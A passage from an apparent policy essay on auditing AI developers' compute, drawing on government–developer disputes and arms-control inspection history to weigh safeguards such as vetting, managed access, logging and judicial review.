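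### Disputes between governments and AI developers

In the best-known American dispute, over a military contract, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to require compute reporting, or to designate the company a supply-chain risk. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation.

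The department argued that a supplier couldn't decide how the armed forces used a lawful tool, and that a supplier that might restrict its product during an operation was a risk. Anthropic said officials were punishing it for its views on AI safety. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding they were probably illegal retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

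A dispute in Missouri was closer to an inspection because the state demanded documents. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent the demands to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over claims that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He said he was protecting consumers from deception, but critics said he was using consumer law to punish answers he disliked.

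French prosecutors sought access to X's recommendation algorithm while investigating its possible manipulation. X, which belongs to the same group as the AI developer xAI, refused in July 2025 and called the investigation politically motivated. It objected to two researchers it believed would examine the algorithm, one of whom had campaigned for people to leave X. The other said he wasn't involved. Prosecutors later widened the inquiry to xAI's chatbot, Grok, and searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. They said they wanted X to obey French law, while X called the search political theatre.

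These disputes show that developers already suspect political motives when officials ask for access, and that courts sometimes find the suspicion plausible, though none of the disputes concerned a compute figure.

### Pressure on private auditors

A private auditor wouldn't necessarily protect a developer from such pressure, since the state could threaten the auditor's licence. In 2025 Trump issued orders against several large law firms, directing agencies to suspend the firms' security clearances and review their clients' government contracts. The administration accused the firms of partisan litigation and discriminatory hiring. Nine firms avoided or ended such measures by promising free legal work worth almost $1 billion in total. Four others sued, and federal judges struck down the orders against them.

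A compute auditor would be more vulnerable than those firms, because it would lose its whole business if it lost its licence, while a law firm can keep most of its clients without security clearances. The law could list the grounds for revoking a licence and let the auditor keep working until an independent judge had heard its case, except where there was strong evidence of fraud.

### What each safeguard would have prevented

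| Safeguard | Where it could have helped | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting and refusal of individuals | UNSCOM inspectors with a second employer | Littlejohn, who had authorised access |
| Managed access | Copying of records unrelated to the check | Antennas hidden in the monitoring equipment |
| Limits on use | Use of UNSCOM's intercepts to choose bombing targets | People who break the rules, as Littlejohn and Collins did |
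| Random selection | Repeated inspections of a critic | Favours during an inspection; leaked lists, as at KPMG |
| Separation from intelligence agencies | Inspectors who reported to their own governments | Secret infiltration |
| Logged access | Tracing who copied a file | Details that an inspector memorises |
| Judicial review | Unlawful retaliation against a developer | Harm done before a ruling; favours that nobody challenges |

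Vetting inspectors works only if the vetters are independent of whoever might send a spy. The American government, for example, was unlikely to screen out its own agents in Iraq. The inspected party can help by rejecting individual inspectors, but it may reject the best ones. IAEA safeguards agreements let states refuse proposed inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. A compute law could let a developer reject one inspector without giving a reason and require evidence of a conflict of interest to reject any others.

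The Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty, sets out detailed rules for managed access. During a challenge inspection, a state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a random sample of buildings instead of opening all of them. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid is unrelated to banned weapons. A data centre operator could cover other customers' labels and let inspectors choose 20 of 200 rows of chips to count. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would give inspectors less to see by accident.

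The inspectors' equipment needs separate rules. Inspectors could bring two identical power meters and let the developer choose one to take apart while they install the other. If both meters contained a hidden transmitter, the developer might find it. But if Gellman's account is right, Iraqi technicians handled the relays for years without finding the antennas.

Blix tried to separate UNSCOM's successor from intelligence agencies. Its staff had UN contracts, and one specialist received all outside intelligence. In Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections*, he said he would give intelligence suppliers nothing in return and "throw out" anyone who worked for another agency. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN panel had already recommended using UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible. Complete separation proved difficult.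 Blix later told the Iraq Inquiry that his team had probably told suppliers whether their tips were right. Compute inspectors would face the same difficulty, because intelligence agencies may be the first to notice an undeclared data centre.

The drawback of random selection is that inspectors may spend too much time on low-risk developers. Blix compared IAEA inspectors to airport security staff, who check everyone the same way, and recalled complaints that the agency spent more time on Canada than on Libya. A compute regulator could choose most inspections at random but investigate any developer when it has specific evidence, such as a cloud invoice that doesn't match the declaration. It would have to record the evidence before choosing the developer, so a court could check that it hadn't invented a reason afterwards.

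### Logging inspectors without revealing their tests

A developer wants a record of every file inspectors open so that it can trace leaks, but inspectors want to keep their choices of files secret. The Commission's power to disable a developer's logging protects the inspectors' secrecy but makes leaks harder for the developer to trace.

An independent records officer could keep the log instead. Each day, the officer would send the developer a cryptographic commitment to the log, so that nobody could secretly change it later. If secrets leaked, a judge could open the log. In a compute audit, the developer could usually see the log once the audit was over, because its records of a finished run wouldn't change. Tests of a model's dangerous abilities would need to stay secret for longer if officials wanted to reuse them.

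A log is useful only if someone reads it, and even then it may not reveal misuse. Littlejohn disguised his searches by making them broader than he needed, and he uploaded the data to a private website to avoid controls on large downloads. An inspector who copied a training recipe during a legitimate review might leave no unusual entry in the log.

Courts can punish misuse and stop an unlawful inspection, but they can't take back a training method that a rival has learned. Cases of favouritism also rarely reach them. The Commission's rules partly address this. If the Commission opened proceedings because a company that builds products on a model complained, it must hear that company before closing them without a decision. A rival developer that doesn't build on the model has no such right under that rule.
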